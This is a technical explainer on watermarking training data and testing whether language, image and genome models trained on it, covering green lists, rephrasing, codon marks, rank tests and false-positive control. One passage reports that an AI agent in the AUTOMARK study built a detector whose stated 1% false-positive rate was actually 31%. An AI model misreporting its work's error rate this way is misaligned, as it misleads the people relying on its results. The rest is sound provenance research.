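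### Radioactive images

In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) worked with image classifiers, which assign a picture to a class such as "goldfish" or "teapot". An ordinary image watermark leaves no usable trace in a classifier, because the classifier learns only patterns that help it tell the classes apart. Sablayrolles and colleagues therefore designed a mark that helps slightly with telling them apart.

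A classifier has two parts. The first, the feature extractor, turns an image into a list of *d* numbers called features. The second holds a list of *d* numbers for each class and picks the class whose list best fits the image's features. Any list of *d* numbers can be treated as a direction in a space with *d* dimensions, and the method works with these directions:

1. The data holder draws a random direction *u* for each class. These directions are the key.
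2. A program adjusts the pixels of each image until its features, as the holder's own extractor computes them, have moved along the *u* of its class. The program limits how far any pixel can change, so the image looks the same to the eye.
3. The trainer trains a new classifier on the images. Since the marked goldfish all lean towards the same *u*, leaning that way becomes weak evidence of a goldfish, and the classifier's direction for goldfish turns slightly towards *u*.
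4. The new model arranges its features differently from the holder's extractor. To align them, the tester runs unmarked images through both and finds the linear conversion that best turns one set of features into the other.
5. The tester converts the classifier's directions in the same way and measures the cosine between each one and its *u*. A cosine of 1 means that they point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

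If the model was never exposed to the marks, its direction for a class can't depend on *u*, which the holder drew at random. The squared cosines between any direction and *d* perpendicular axes add up to 1, and *u* is equally likely to point anywhere, so its squared cosine with that direction averages 1/*d*. The cosine itself averages 0 because *u* and its opposite are equally likely, so its variance is also 1/*d*. With 512 features, the standard deviation is about 0.044, and a cosine of 0.2 or more would occur by chance about once in 400,000 draws. The tester calculates a p-value for each class and combines them using Fisher's method, a standard formula for independent tests.

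Sablayrolles and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. When they marked 1% of the images and trained a ResNet-18 network from scratch, the p-value was below 10⁻⁴, and the model's accuracy changed no more than it normally does between training runs. The 1% result depended on the usual practice of cropping training images at random. When they trained on only the centre of each image, the p-value was about 0.2.

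The marks also worked on network architectures other than the one used to make them. With 1% of the data marked, the p-value was about 10⁻⁷ for ResNet-50 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for DenseNet-121. It was 0.007 for VGG-16, which needed 2% marked to get below 10⁻⁴.

All of these tests require the model's weights. Without them, a tester can compare the model's loss on marked and unmarked images, but this worked only when at least 20% of the training images carried the mark. With fewer, the model did better on the unmarked images.

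Sablayrolles and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, blending a fixed noise pattern into the images of one class. The trained model was more confident about images with the pattern in about 90% of cases, but any similar noise had the same effect, so the result couldn't show that the model had trained on this particular pattern. The advantage of a random direction *u* is that a tester can calculate how often an unrelated direction would do as well.

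Sablayrolles and colleagues expect that a trainer who analysed the features could find the marking directions. They present the method as a proof of concept that works when the trainer isn't looking for a mark.

### Green lists

Text can carry a mark only where several words would work equally well, because any change to a word is visible, unlike a small change to a pixel. Developers had already used the choice among such words in watermarks meant to identify machine-written text.

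Before each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. In a green-list watermark, a program combines the secret key with the last few tokens, called the window, and uses the result to pick a random part of the vocabulary as "green". It then adds a fixed bonus δ to the score of every green token. If the green tokens had a total probability of *P*, they now have

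*P*·e^δ / (*P*·e^δ + 1 − *P*).

If green tokens start with 25% of the probability, a bonus of 3 raises their share to 87%. The bonus does little when one token is nearly certain. After "Escherichia", a model might put 99.9% of its probability on "coli". If "coli" isn't green, the same bonus raises the green tokens' share only from 0.1% to 2%.

Anyone with the key can compute the green list for each window and count the green tokens in a text. If half the vocabulary is green each time, unmarked text should have about 50 green tokens in every 100, and the probability of 65 or more is about 0.2%.

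A model that trains on marked text learns to predict its tokens, so it picks up a slight preference for green ones. It doesn't learn the rule behind them, because the green lists for different windows are unrelated. The preference therefore exists only after windows that occurred in the marked text. If a tester looks for the watermark in whatever the model writes, most windows will carry no trace of it.

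### Testing a model for green tokens

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) worked out where to look for the mark. They had Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama-2-chat write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens in all. They made one set with a green-list watermark and one without. They then fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures of the two, with 0% to 100% of the text marked.

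With open access, the tester uses reading mode. The window at each position comes from the marked text, so every prediction follows a window where the model could have learned a preference. The tester takes the model's most likely token at each position and counts how many are green. Each combination of window and token is scored only once, because repeats can cause false alarms.

With closed access, the tester has to prompt the model and score its answers. Sander and colleagues used about 10,000 prompts and ignored any token whose window didn't occur in the marked text. In one comparison, this filter lowered the p-value from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² with the same number of tokens.

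The results also depended on whether the tester had the texts the trainer might have used, or only other texts with the same watermark. Sander and colleagues call these cases supervised and unsupervised.

| | Tester has the texts used in training | Tester has only other texts with the same mark |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| Closed access | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with about 10% marked |

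The institute would be in the more favourable case because it keeps a copy of everything it marks. It may not know which part of its data the company used, but the test can still detect the mark. Sander and colleagues tested this with open access to a model and 5% of its training text marked. They mixed new texts into those they fed to the model, and the p-value was still around 10⁻⁶ when only one text in a thousand had been in the training data.

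Sander and colleagues could also detect training without a mark when they had open access to the model and the exact training texts. They compared the model's loss on those texts with its loss on new texts from the same generator, and again reached a p-value of 10⁻³⁰. But this stopped working when less than about 2% of the tester's texts had been in the training data. It also requires new texts of exactly the same kind. These are easy to get from a language model, but the institute doesn't have them for its measurements.

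The trace became stronger the more closely the model fitted the marked text. Sander and colleagues marked all of the training text and scored 10,000 predictions in reading mode, using new marked texts. The p-value fell from about 10⁻²¹ after one pass through the data to about 10⁻³³ after three and 10⁻³⁵ after four. Raising the learning rate tenfold, which makes larger adjustments to the weights at each step, lowered the p-value from 10⁻³² to 10⁻⁵⁸. Training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model weakened the trace, giving a p-value of 10⁻¹¹. A model with 13 billion weights gave almost the same result as one with 7 billion.

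The length of the window mattered even more. In a closed-access test on 30,000 tokens, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with a window of one token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. Short windows recur often, so the model has more chances to learn which tokens are green after each. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion pairs, most of which occur rarely or never in a dataset.

Sander and colleagues warn against treating 5% as a general threshold, because the threshold depends on the watermark and on how the trainer fine-tunes the model. They tested only fine-tuning, not a full training run.

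### Rephrasing human-written text

A language model adds a green-list watermark as it writes, but people wrote most of the text that data holders want to protect. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) describes how to watermark existing text by having a model rephrase it. The holder splits each document into chunks and asks a model, with the watermark active, to rephrase them one by one without changing the meaning. The holder then releases the new version in place of the old.

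Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, tested whether a model trained on such text carries a trace. They rephrased the questions in ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two science tests, and 5,000 questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. They then trained models with a billion weights from scratch on 10 billion tokens, replacing an ordinary training batch at intervals with one made up of the rephrased tests.

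| Batches replaced, out of 10,000 | ARC-Easy (112,000 tokens) | ARC-Challenge (64,000 tokens) | MMLU questions (325,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | below 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹² |

Four batches out of 10,000 are 0.04% of the training data, far less than the 5% in the fine-tuning experiment. The tester had the exact texts and open access, which helps explain the difference. Detection was easier in the larger tests because the tester had more tokens to score.

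Reading mode is a strong test because it scores so many tokens. After 16 batches, 53% of the model's predictions on ARC-Easy were green, compared with 50% expected by chance. In 100 predictions, 53 or more would be green by luck about 31% of the time. But the tester could score 47,000 predictions, which gave a p-value of about 10⁻³⁹.

With these small datasets, longer windows worked better than short ones, the reverse of the earlier result. Each combination of window and token counts only once, and short windows repeat so often that little is left to score. With no window, so that the same tokens were green everywhere, only about 5,000 predictions counted and the p-value was 10⁻⁶. This problem didn't arise in the earlier experiment, which scored the same number of tokens for every window length. A data holder has to choose the window length before releasing the data, and a window of two tokens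 worked reasonably well in both studies.

The strength of the trace also matched how much the models benefited from the questions. Smaller models needed more exposure to learn them. A model with a billion weights gained about six percentage points on the MMLU questions after four batches, as did one with 360 million weights after eight and one with 135 million after 16. All three had p-values around 10⁻⁵.

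In all these experiments, the suspect model used the same tokenizer as the model that did the rephrasing. If the tokenizers differ, the tester can score only the tokens they share, and the test loses power.

Gumbel-max is a suitable alternative to green lists. The key and the window assign each possible next token a random number *r* between 0 and 1, and the program picks the token with the highest *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the token's probability. Averaged over all keys, the program picks each token with its original probability. Fernandez and colleagues found that Gumbel-max gave the best balance between quality and detectability under ordinary sampling. *TextSeal* (2026) compares watermarks by training student models on marked step-by-step solutions to problems. In this comparison, Gumbel-max left the strongest trace when every method used the same amount of data.

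WaterMax, by contrast, would be dangerous to use because it can produce false positives. It writes several unmarked versions of each passage and keeps the one with the most green tokens. A model that has never seen the passage may well predict the same natural wording, so its predictions will be green too often. When Fernandez and colleagues ran the reading-mode test on a model with no exposure to the mark, the p-value was one in a million with WaterMax text and 0.93 with green-list text.

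### What rephrasing can damage

Most test questions remained useful after rephrasing. Llama models scored about as well on the rephrased ARC-Easy as on the original, and ranked in the same order. But some questions, especially mathematical ones, stopped making sense, and Sander and colleagues note that such failures can be hard to spot. For example, the model with 8 billion weights garbled a question about the force needed to accelerate an object, while a model with 70 billion weights rephrased it correctly. But the larger model gave such high probability to its most likely tokens that it needed a bonus of 8 to produce as many green tokens as the smaller one did with a bonus of 2.

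Fernandez and colleagues marked passages from Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. In one, Scrooge sits by a very low fire that is no use on such a bitter night, but in the marked version the low fire's flames burn fiercely. The rewritten passage scored 0.925 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, so a holder who relied on that score would have accepted it. In a toxicity report, the same kind of error could turn a weak effect into a strong one.

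A model asked to rephrase a long document may also start to summarise it. When Fernandez and colleagues had a model rephrase 4,000-token passages in one go, the results averaged only 70% of the original length. Rephrasing in 500-token chunks raised the average to 86%.

Code shows the conflict most clearly, because running a program shows whether it still works. Fernandez and colleagues had a model with 8 billion weights rewrite short functions. At a normal temperature, 92% of the marked functions passed their tests, but the watermark was detectable in only 3% of those that passed, at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand. At a higher temperature, detection rose to 29% and the share of working functions fell to 71%. A model with 70 billion weights kept at least 90% of the functions working, but with almost no detectable watermark.

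These figures are for single functions, most of them under 200 tokens, and a holder with thousands of functions could combine the evidence. But the conflict remains, because the mark exists only where the wording can vary. Technical writing contains many details that can't be reworded, such as doses, units, gene names and equations.

The institute could therefore limit rephrasing to the descriptions and notes around its measurements, and have a scientist check the rephrased text. Sander and colleagues suggest something similar for mathematics and code, where marked text could go around a question instead of into it. A company that keeps only the measurements would discard the mark, just as it would discard a canary string in a comments field.

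### Marks in biological sequences

Different three-letter groups of DNA, called codons, can be synonyms. For example, GGA, GGC, GGG and GGT all stand for glycine, one of the amino acids that make up proteins. Bloomfield and colleagues mention swapping such codons as one way to watermark restricted pathogen data.

*Securing the Language of Life* (2025) describes two watermarks for model-generated DNA. One of them, DNAMark, changes only the third letter of selected codons, so that the protein stays the same. A green list is awkward for DNA because there are only four letters. If two are green, the letter that the protein requires may well be one of the other two.

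A codon mark also disappears when someone translates the DNA into protein, because all four glycine codons become the same glycine. A company that trains a protein model on the translated sequences would therefore be using unmarked data. The second method, CentralMark, is meant to survive translation. According to *GenoTrace* (Yang and Liu, 2026), it does this by changing the middle letter of a codon. That nearly always changes the amino acid, which may be acceptable in a newly designed protein but would be an error in a record of a natural virus.

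Most of this research is about identifying marked sequences, not models trained on them. For example, *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) describes a watermark built into two genome models. Its test found all 3,088 marked sequences from each model, even after a one-letter change, insertion or deletion. The paper makes no claim about whether the sequences still function biologically. Such a test could help the institute recognise a leaked file, but it doesn't show whether a model learned from the file.

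As of early October 2026, Yang and Liu's paper was the only known test of whether a genome model trained on marked DNA carries a trace of the mark. They used GenomeOcean, a family of genome models with 4,096 tokens. Most of these tokens stand for several DNA letters each, which makes green lists practical. A model with 500 million weights generated 2,000 DNA sequences with a green-list watermark. Yang and Liu replaced a quarter of these sequences with fragments of real genomes, mainly from the bacterium *E. coli*, and fine-tuned a model with 100 million weights on the mixture. They then generated sequences with the smaller model, with the watermark switched off, and counted the green tokens.

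With an ordinary green list, 92.3% of the smaller model's sequences carried the trace, meaning they had more green tokens than the threshold allowed. Yang and Liu also designed a version that gives a larger bonus to tokens with more letters in the third position of a codon and with codons that the organism prefers. This version raised the detection rate only slightly, to 94.5%, but it raised the average score from about 4 to 18 standard deviations above chance.

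The threshold should have flagged only 1% of sequences from an unmarked model, but in experiments with DNA from five sources it flagged between 7.5% and 10.7%. It flagged 89.3% to 95.0% of sequences from models trained on marked DNA. The difference is large, but a data holder couldn't cite 1% as the false positive rate in an accusation.

The institute's situation would be harder in several ways. Three quarters of the training sequences in the main experiment were marked, and both models used the same tokens. A company might mix the institute's data with trillions of other letters, and its model might read DNA one letter at a time. The marked sequences were new DNA generated by a model, while the institute has to preserve sequences that already exist. The version with codon preferences doesn't solve this, because it makes some tokens more likely without guaranteeing that the protein stays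 the same. Yang and Liu's additional experiments include a secret-key swap between synonymous codons, which is closer to what the institute would need, but the detection rates above are for DNA marked as the model generated it.

There is less evidence for proteins. Yang and Liu mention FoldMark, a watermark for protein structures, but no known study has trained a protein model on marked sequences and then tested the model for traces of the mark. Marking laboratory measurements this way would require changing the measured values.

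## Setting the probability of a false accusation

If the institute accused a company based on a test like Yang and Liu's, the company's lawyers would ask how often the test flags models that weren't trained on the marked data, and the institute's answer could be wrong by a factor of ten. The institute needs an error rate that doesn't depend on guesses about how such models behave.

### Why a model's confidence isn't enough

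*Membership inference* means working out from a model's confidence whether a text was in its training data. In the simplest version, the tester measures the model's loss on the text and concludes that the model trained on it if the loss is low enough. The test requires no mark, so a data holder could try it even on data already public.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that no method of this kind can prove to a judge that a model trained on an arbitrary text. The false-positive rate is the probability that the model would have had such a low loss on the text if it had trained on everything else but not that text. To measure this, someone would have to retrain the model many times without the text. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and even if they did, retraining a large model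 many times would cost too much. Researchers can do this with small models, but the rate they find applies only to those models.

Some researchers have instead compared the disputed text with texts that the model can't have been trained on, usually because they are too recent. But recent texts differ in other ways. If the institute compared its old virus records with ones made after the company finished training, the new records might mention newly discovered strains. The model would then predict the new records less accurately than the old ones, even if it had been trained on neither.

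The comparison also measures the wrong thing, because it shows one model's loss on many texts, while the false-positive rate is the share of innocent models that would have such a low loss on the disputed text. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, half of all innocent models happen to have a loss of 0 on the disputed text, and every innocent model has a loss of 1 on every other text. The comparison would suggest a false-positive rate of zero, when the true rate is 50%.

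Choosing the two sets of texts from just before and just after the end of data collection makes them more alike. Zhang and colleagues discuss a test of this kind on OpenLLaMA, an open model whose data collection ended in February 2023. The test compared scientific papers posted in the month before that date with papers posted in the month after. It doesn't cover older papers, so it can easily miss that a model was trained on scientific papers. If the developers collected their papers in 2022, for example, the model would have trained on none of the papers being tested.

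Another proposal is to compare a published text with its author's unpublished drafts. The final version is usually better written, which could lower the model's loss on it even if the model never trained on it. Publication also affects what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because it would have trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages. The institute's published measurements would have a similar effect if other scientists quoted them.

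Membership inference can be very accurate. Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, fine-tuned many copies of a model with 1.7 billion weights on documents about invented events, and compared several ways of telling which copies had trained on which documents. At the lowest level of exposure to the documents, a simple comparison of losses had an AUC of 0.98, while a green-list watermark had 0.57, barely better than guessing. But to turn a loss into a decision, the tester needs similar documents that the model hasn't seen, and the researchers had these because they controlled the training. A mark can therefore be less sensitive than a comparison of losses and still be better evidence, because the tester can calculate its false-positive rate without such documents.

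### Ranking the true key

Zhang and colleagues propose that the data holder create the missing comparison before releasing the data. A news site could draw a random nine-digit number for each article and hide it in the page's code. Every other nine-digit number would be equally likely to be drawn, so the site could use the undrawn numbers to measure how the model treats a number it has never seen. This works only if the draw is random and the number doesn't affect anything else in the training data. The number is unlikely to influence other articles because it is meaningless and hidden from readers.

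The test that follows from this works for any mark with a random key:

1. Before release, the holder draws a key at random and marks the data with it.
2. To test a model, the holder draws *M* − 1 further keys in the same way and never uses them to mark anything.
3. The holder scores the model on all *M* keys. The score could be the loss on a random string, for instance, or the number of green tokens.
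4. The holder sorts the keys from the strongest sign of training to the weakest and finds the true key's rank, *r*.
5. The p-value is *r*/*M*.

Suppose the model never had any contact with the mark. Its scores on the *M* keys would then not depend on which key the holder used, so ranking the scores first and drawing the true key afterwards would give the same result. The true key would be equally likely to take any of the *M* places, so the probability that it ranks in the first *r* is *r*/*M*.

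Suppose the institute has put a random string in its files and compares the company's model's loss on that string with its loss on 999 unused strings. If only three of the unused strings have a lower loss, the true string ranks fourth, and the p-value is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. If the institute decided in advance to accuse the company at a p-value of 1% or less, it would make the accusation for any rank from first to tenth. When strings tie, the institute should give its own string the worst of the tied ranks, so that any error favours the company.

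The calculation requires no assumptions about the kind of model, the rest of its training data or how its losses are distributed. But the p-value can't be lower than 1/*M*, here 0.1%. To report a p-value of one in a million, the institute would need a million keys. This is practical with a green-list watermark, because the tester can record the model's predictions once and then count the green tokens under each key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a million keys for each test.

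A holder can get a smaller p-value from fewer keys by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. The z-scores that Wei and colleagues report for random strings can be converted to p-values this way. A z-score of −4 corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 30,000, although 1,000 strings can't show whether the curve still fits that far from its centre. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also report such extrapolated values, but only p-values based on rank are guaranteed.

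### Secret word pairs

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, apply the same reasoning to a mark that can be detected from generated text alone. Their secret key is 250 word pairs, drawn at random from words that are common in the dataset but not among the most common. They edit the dataset so that the two words of each pair appear in the same question more often than before.

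For each question, a program finds the secret word pairs with exactly one word in the text. A language model then decides whether the missing word could be added, or the present one removed, without changing the meaning. Another model makes the edits. In one example, the original question was which activity would help protect the natural habitats of animals. The edited version refers to an action "by people on the planet" and replaces "animals" with "wildlife".

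Huang and colleagues used GPT-5 to go through the dataset three times in this way. They added about one word per question and removed about two in the first round, and made fewer changes in later rounds.

To test a model, they ask it 20,000 times to write a question. For every possible pair of words, including those not in the key, they calculate how strongly one word's presence in an answer is associated with the other's. They then subtract the same figure for the original, unmarked dataset and count the pair as raised if the difference is at least 0.03. If the model trained on the marked questions, an unusually large share of the secret pairs should be raised.

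Let *N* be the number of possible pairs, *K* the number of raised pairs, *d* the number of pairs in the key and *X* the number of raised pairs in the key. The p-value is the probability that a random draw of *d* pairs would contain at least *X* raised ones:

p = the sum, for *x* from *X* to the smaller of *d* and *K*, of C(*K*, *x*) · C(*N* − *K*, *d* − *x*) / C(*N*, *d*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. This distribution is hypergeometric, and it also describes the number of red balls in a handful taken from an urn.

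The model's 20,000 answers determine which pairs are raised, and the key plays no part in that calculation. If the answers are independent of the key, then for any fixed set of answers the key is still a random draw of *d* pairs from *N*, so *X* follows the hypergeometric distribution exactly. A p-value of 5% or less then occurs in at most 5% of draws. This is true whatever answers an innocent model gives, so the p-value is valid.

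Suppose, for example, that there are 20 possible pairs, five of them secret, and the model's answers raise six pairs, four of which are secret. Of the C(20, 5) = 15,504 possible keys, C(6, 4) × C(14, 1) = 210 contain exactly four raised pairs and C(6, 5) = 6 contain five. The p-value is therefore 216/15,504, or about 1.4%.

A more realistic example might have 100,000 possible pairs, of which 2,000 are raised. A key of 250 pairs would then contain about five raised pairs by chance. If it contained 12, the p-value would be about 0.5%.

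The proof doesn't require independence among the answers or among the pairs, which is useful because pairs that share a word may well rise together. But the tester must choose the threshold of 0.03 without looking at how the secret pairs performed. Huang and colleagues chose it with a separate set of keys.

They marked 1,000 questions from each of three tests and fine-tuned four models on them for three epochs. They repeated this with five different keys. The table gives the median p-values.

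| Model | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

All 12 median p-values are below 0.01, and 58 of the 60 runs had a p-value below 0.05. A closed-access test for a green-list watermark reached that level in only 10 runs, and TRACE, another method that needs only generated text, reached it in 36. The comparison puts green lists at some disadvantage, because Huang and colleagues gave green tokens a bonus of 1, while Sander and colleagues used 3 in their main experiments.

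The mark also survived some dilution. Huang and colleagues mixed the marked ARC-Challenge questions with abstracts of scientific papers. When the marked questions made up 3.3% of the fine-tuning text, the median p-value was still below 0.05 for all four models. At 0.7%, it was below 0.05 only for the two larger models. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether the mark would survive a full training run.

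A language model judged that the correct answer was unchanged in 96% of the edited MMLU questions, compared with 82% after rephrasing with a green list. One reason may be that Huang and colleagues could use a stronger model, GPT-5, for the edits. A green-list watermark requires control over the rephrasing model's token probabilities, which GPT-5's developer doesn't offer. For the institute, one damaged record in 25 would still be too many, so a scientist would have to check each edit.

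### How a stated rate can be wrong

All these guarantees require the model's behaviour to be independent of the key, and the tester can accidentally break that condition during the test. Sander and colleagues used closed access to test models that had never trained on watermarked data. They prompted the models with watermarked instructions and counted green tokens in the answers. Although they counted each combination of window and token only once, as earlier work on watermarks had recommended, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰, which would have looked like overwhelming proof that the models had trained on watermarked data.

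The prompts had caused the low p-values, because models often repeat parts of a question in the answer and the questions were full of green tokens. Sander and colleagues therefore also ignored any window that occurred in the prompt, which raised the average p-value to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected of an innocent model. In reading mode, a similar rule raised the average from 0.05 to 0.46.

Ranking the true key against unused ones wouldn't have helped, because the true key ranks first when a model repeats marked text. The word-pair test avoids this problem by always using the same short prompt, which contains no trace of the key.

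The guarantee also fails if the detector uses evidence unrelated to the key. In *AUTOMARK*, Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) had AI agents design watermarks for machine-written text. One agent's detector ranked the true key against 1,023 decoys, but it also flagged any text that a separate classifier labeled as machine-written. The classifier, which the agent had calibrated on human writing, flagged 31% of chatbot replies with no watermark, although the detector's stated false-positive rate was 1%.

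The usual formula for green lists treats each scored token as an independent coin toss, so even a careful test can give the wrong p-value if the tokens are not independent. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report that in their preliminary attempts to reproduce earlier results, this assumption could fail even after they removed repeats, especially in reading mode. An existing model's usual wording may happen to agree with a particular key on a particular set of documents. The team therefore replaced the formula with the rank test.

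A similar problem has been measured in STAMP, a test from *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025). A language model rephrases each document several times, each time with a green-list watermark under a different key. The holder publishes one version and keeps the others private. For each document, the tester calculates the suspect model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, on the public version and subtracts the average for the private ones. The tester then uses a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is below zero by more than the scatter in the differences would explain.

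This answers one objection to comparing a published text with drafts, because the same process produces all the versions. Rastogi and colleagues show that the precaution is needed. A simple classifier could usually tell human-written originals from rephrased versions, but it couldn't tell versions with different keys apart.

Rastogi and colleagues trained an existing model with a billion weights on another 6.7 billion tokens, which included four marked tests. Each test appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the text. STAMP's p-values ranged from 7 × 10⁻⁴ to 7 × 10⁻⁶. The researchers also ran STAMP on models that hadn't trained on the marked tests and reported no false positives.

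Huang and colleagues checked the false-positive rate by drawing 1,000 sets of keys and running the test on models that had not been trained on the marked data. At a nominal rate of 5%, STAMP flagged up to 15.8% of the draws. The t-test allows for chance differences between documents, but one public key affects the wording of all of them. If a model happens to assign higher probability to the wording that this key produces, the same bias appears across documents, and adding more documents makes the result look more certain.

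Rastogi and colleagues had too few sets of keys to notice such a rate. If STAMP flagged 15.8% of key sets, there would still be a 36% chance that it flagged none of six independently drawn sets. Testing more models with the same marked documents wouldn't fully make up for the small number of key sets, because models with similar training data may share preferences.

Rastogi and colleagues also limit the most extreme 5% of the differences before the t-test, so that a few odd documents don't dominate. Huang and colleagues found that this pushed the average difference for innocent models below zero, towards a false accusation, and left it out of their main comparison. Using different keys for each document, which Rastogi and colleagues mention as an option, might fix this. A model's bias towards particular keys should then largely cancel out across the dataset.

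### The average key and the key in hand

The rank test guarantees an error rate averaged over all the keys the holder might have drawn. But once the holder has marked the data, every future test uses the same key.

The schoolteacher's nonsense questions show the difference. Suppose she chooses the ten answers by coin toss and accuses anyone who matches at least nine. A pupil who has never seen her answer sheet and always ticks the first option has a 1.1% chance of being falsely accused before she tosses the coin. But if the tosses choose the first option nine times, he is certain to be accused, as is every other pupil who always ticks the first option, so the 1.1% no longer describes their risk.

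Kirchenbauer and colleagues found a key like this, which they call warm. It was one of the two keys in their larger experiment, and it gave systematically high scores even with models that hadn't trained on the mark. Over many keys, the p-values for such models were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. The effect appeared when they continued training an existing model, but models trained from scratch showed little or no sign of it.

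Gloaguen and colleagues distinguish two guarantees for detectors of watermarked text. A test is sound over the key if its false-positive rate, averaged over keys, is no higher than stated. It is sound given a key if, in addition, only a small share of keys, such as 5%, give a rate above the stated one. When they checked three established watermarks without correction, two failed the second requirement.

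A test that meets the first requirement will also meet the second if the tester multiplies every p-value by 20. To accuse at the 1% level, the tester then needs an original p-value of 0.05% or less. At that threshold, the false-positive rate averaged over all keys is at most 0.05%. At most 5% of keys can therefore have a rate above 1%, because a larger share would by itself raise the average above 0.05%.

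In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, this precaution lowered the detection rate for paraphrased text by 16 percentage points compared with the smallest multiplier that passed their checks. That multiplier was 1.08 or less for all but one of the agents' designs.

Before releasing anything, the institute can check whether its key is warm by testing it on outside models, none of which can have trained on the marked copies yet. If several of them give low p-values, the institute can draw another key and mark the data again. Kirchenbauer and colleagues similarly suggest that a holder may need to select for "quiet" keys. This check helps, but it can't rule out that the key will be warm for a model that doesn't exist yet.

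### Testing many models

The institute may want to test every new biological model, not just those from a company it suspects. If it tests 200 innocent models and flags any with a p-value of 1% or less, it should expect two false accusations. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Tests that share a single key aren't independent, so false positives may come in clusters, with none for most keys and many for a few.

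The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the probability of even one false accusation at 1%, the institute has to require a p-value of at most 0.01/200 = 0.00005 for each model. The 200 error probabilities then add up to at most 1%. This limit holds even if all the tests share a key, although the 1% is again an average over the keys the institute might have drawn.

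The Šidák correction, which requires independent tests, would set the threshold at 1 − 0.99^(1/200), or 0.00005025. This is less strict, but the difference is too small to matter.

With a threshold of 0.00005, the rank test needs at least 20,000 keys, because with fewer, even ranking first would give too high a p-value. Only five of the 12 median p-values in Huang and colleagues' experiments would meet this threshold. If the institute had also given each of its forty recipients a different mark, it would have to make 200 × 40 = 8,000 comparisons, and the threshold would fall to about one in 800,000.

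The institute has to count every attempt. If it tries three prompts, two ways of scoring and five parts of its dataset on one model, it has run 30 tests, even if it reports only the best result. It should therefore write down the models, prompts, scoring method and threshold before it begins.

### What a rejection establishes

The institute can reject the null hypothesis that the model's behaviour is independent of the key if the p-value is at or below the threshold. The accusation could still be false, because the institute may have drawn a key that happened to match the behaviour of a model that wasn't trained on the marked data. The threshold limits how often this can happen.

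The p-value isn't the probability that the company is innocent. Suppose one in 200 models was trained on the institute's marked copies, and the test detects 80% of such models. At a threshold of 1%, testing 200 models produces an average of 0.8 correct accusations and about two false ones, so only 29% of accusations are correct. At a threshold of 0.005%, the test might detect only 60% of those models, but about 98% of accusations would be correct.

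If the model's answers depend on the key, the institute still has to exclude other ways the key could have reached them before it can conclude that the model was trained on marked text. For example, the key could have leaked, the institute's prompts could have passed the mark to the model, or a search tool could have found a marked file during the test. If the institute has excluded these, the remaining explanation is that the training data contained marked copies or text derived from them. The company may not have known this, and the p-value doesn't show how many of the records it used.

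If the institute tests 200 models and flags one, it could defend a statement like this: "We drew our key at random and kept it secret. If none of the 200 models had trained on text carrying our mark, our procedure would have had at most a 1% chance of flagging even one of them."

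## Working out how much marked data and model access a test needs

Besides a low false-positive rate, the test needs enough statistical power to detect a company that trained on the institute's marked copies. A test that never flags any model has a false-positive rate of zero but is useless. The institute has to plan for this before it releases anything, because it can't mark files that people have already downloaded.

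### A simple power calculation

Suppose the institute rephrases its notes with a green-list watermark and later tests a model in reading mode. An innocent model picks green tokens at a rate *g*, and a model that trained on the notes picks them at a slightly higher rate, *g* + *s*. Over *N* scored tokens, the exposed model should pick *sN* more green tokens than an innocent one. The count also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(*N*·*g*(1 − *g*)). Dividing the expected excess by this standard deviation gives the expected z-score:

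z = *s* · √(*N* / (*g*(1 − *g*)))

If half the vocabulary is green, *g* is 0.5 and the formula becomes z = 2*s*√*N*. If training raises the green rate from 50% to 51%, *s* is 0.01. With 10,000 scored tokens, the expected z-score is then 2, which gives a p-value of about 2%. With 40,000 tokens, the expected z-score is 4 and the p-value is about 1 in 30,000.

Solving for *N* gives the number of tokens the institute needs:

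*N* = *g*(1 − *g*) · (z / *s*)²

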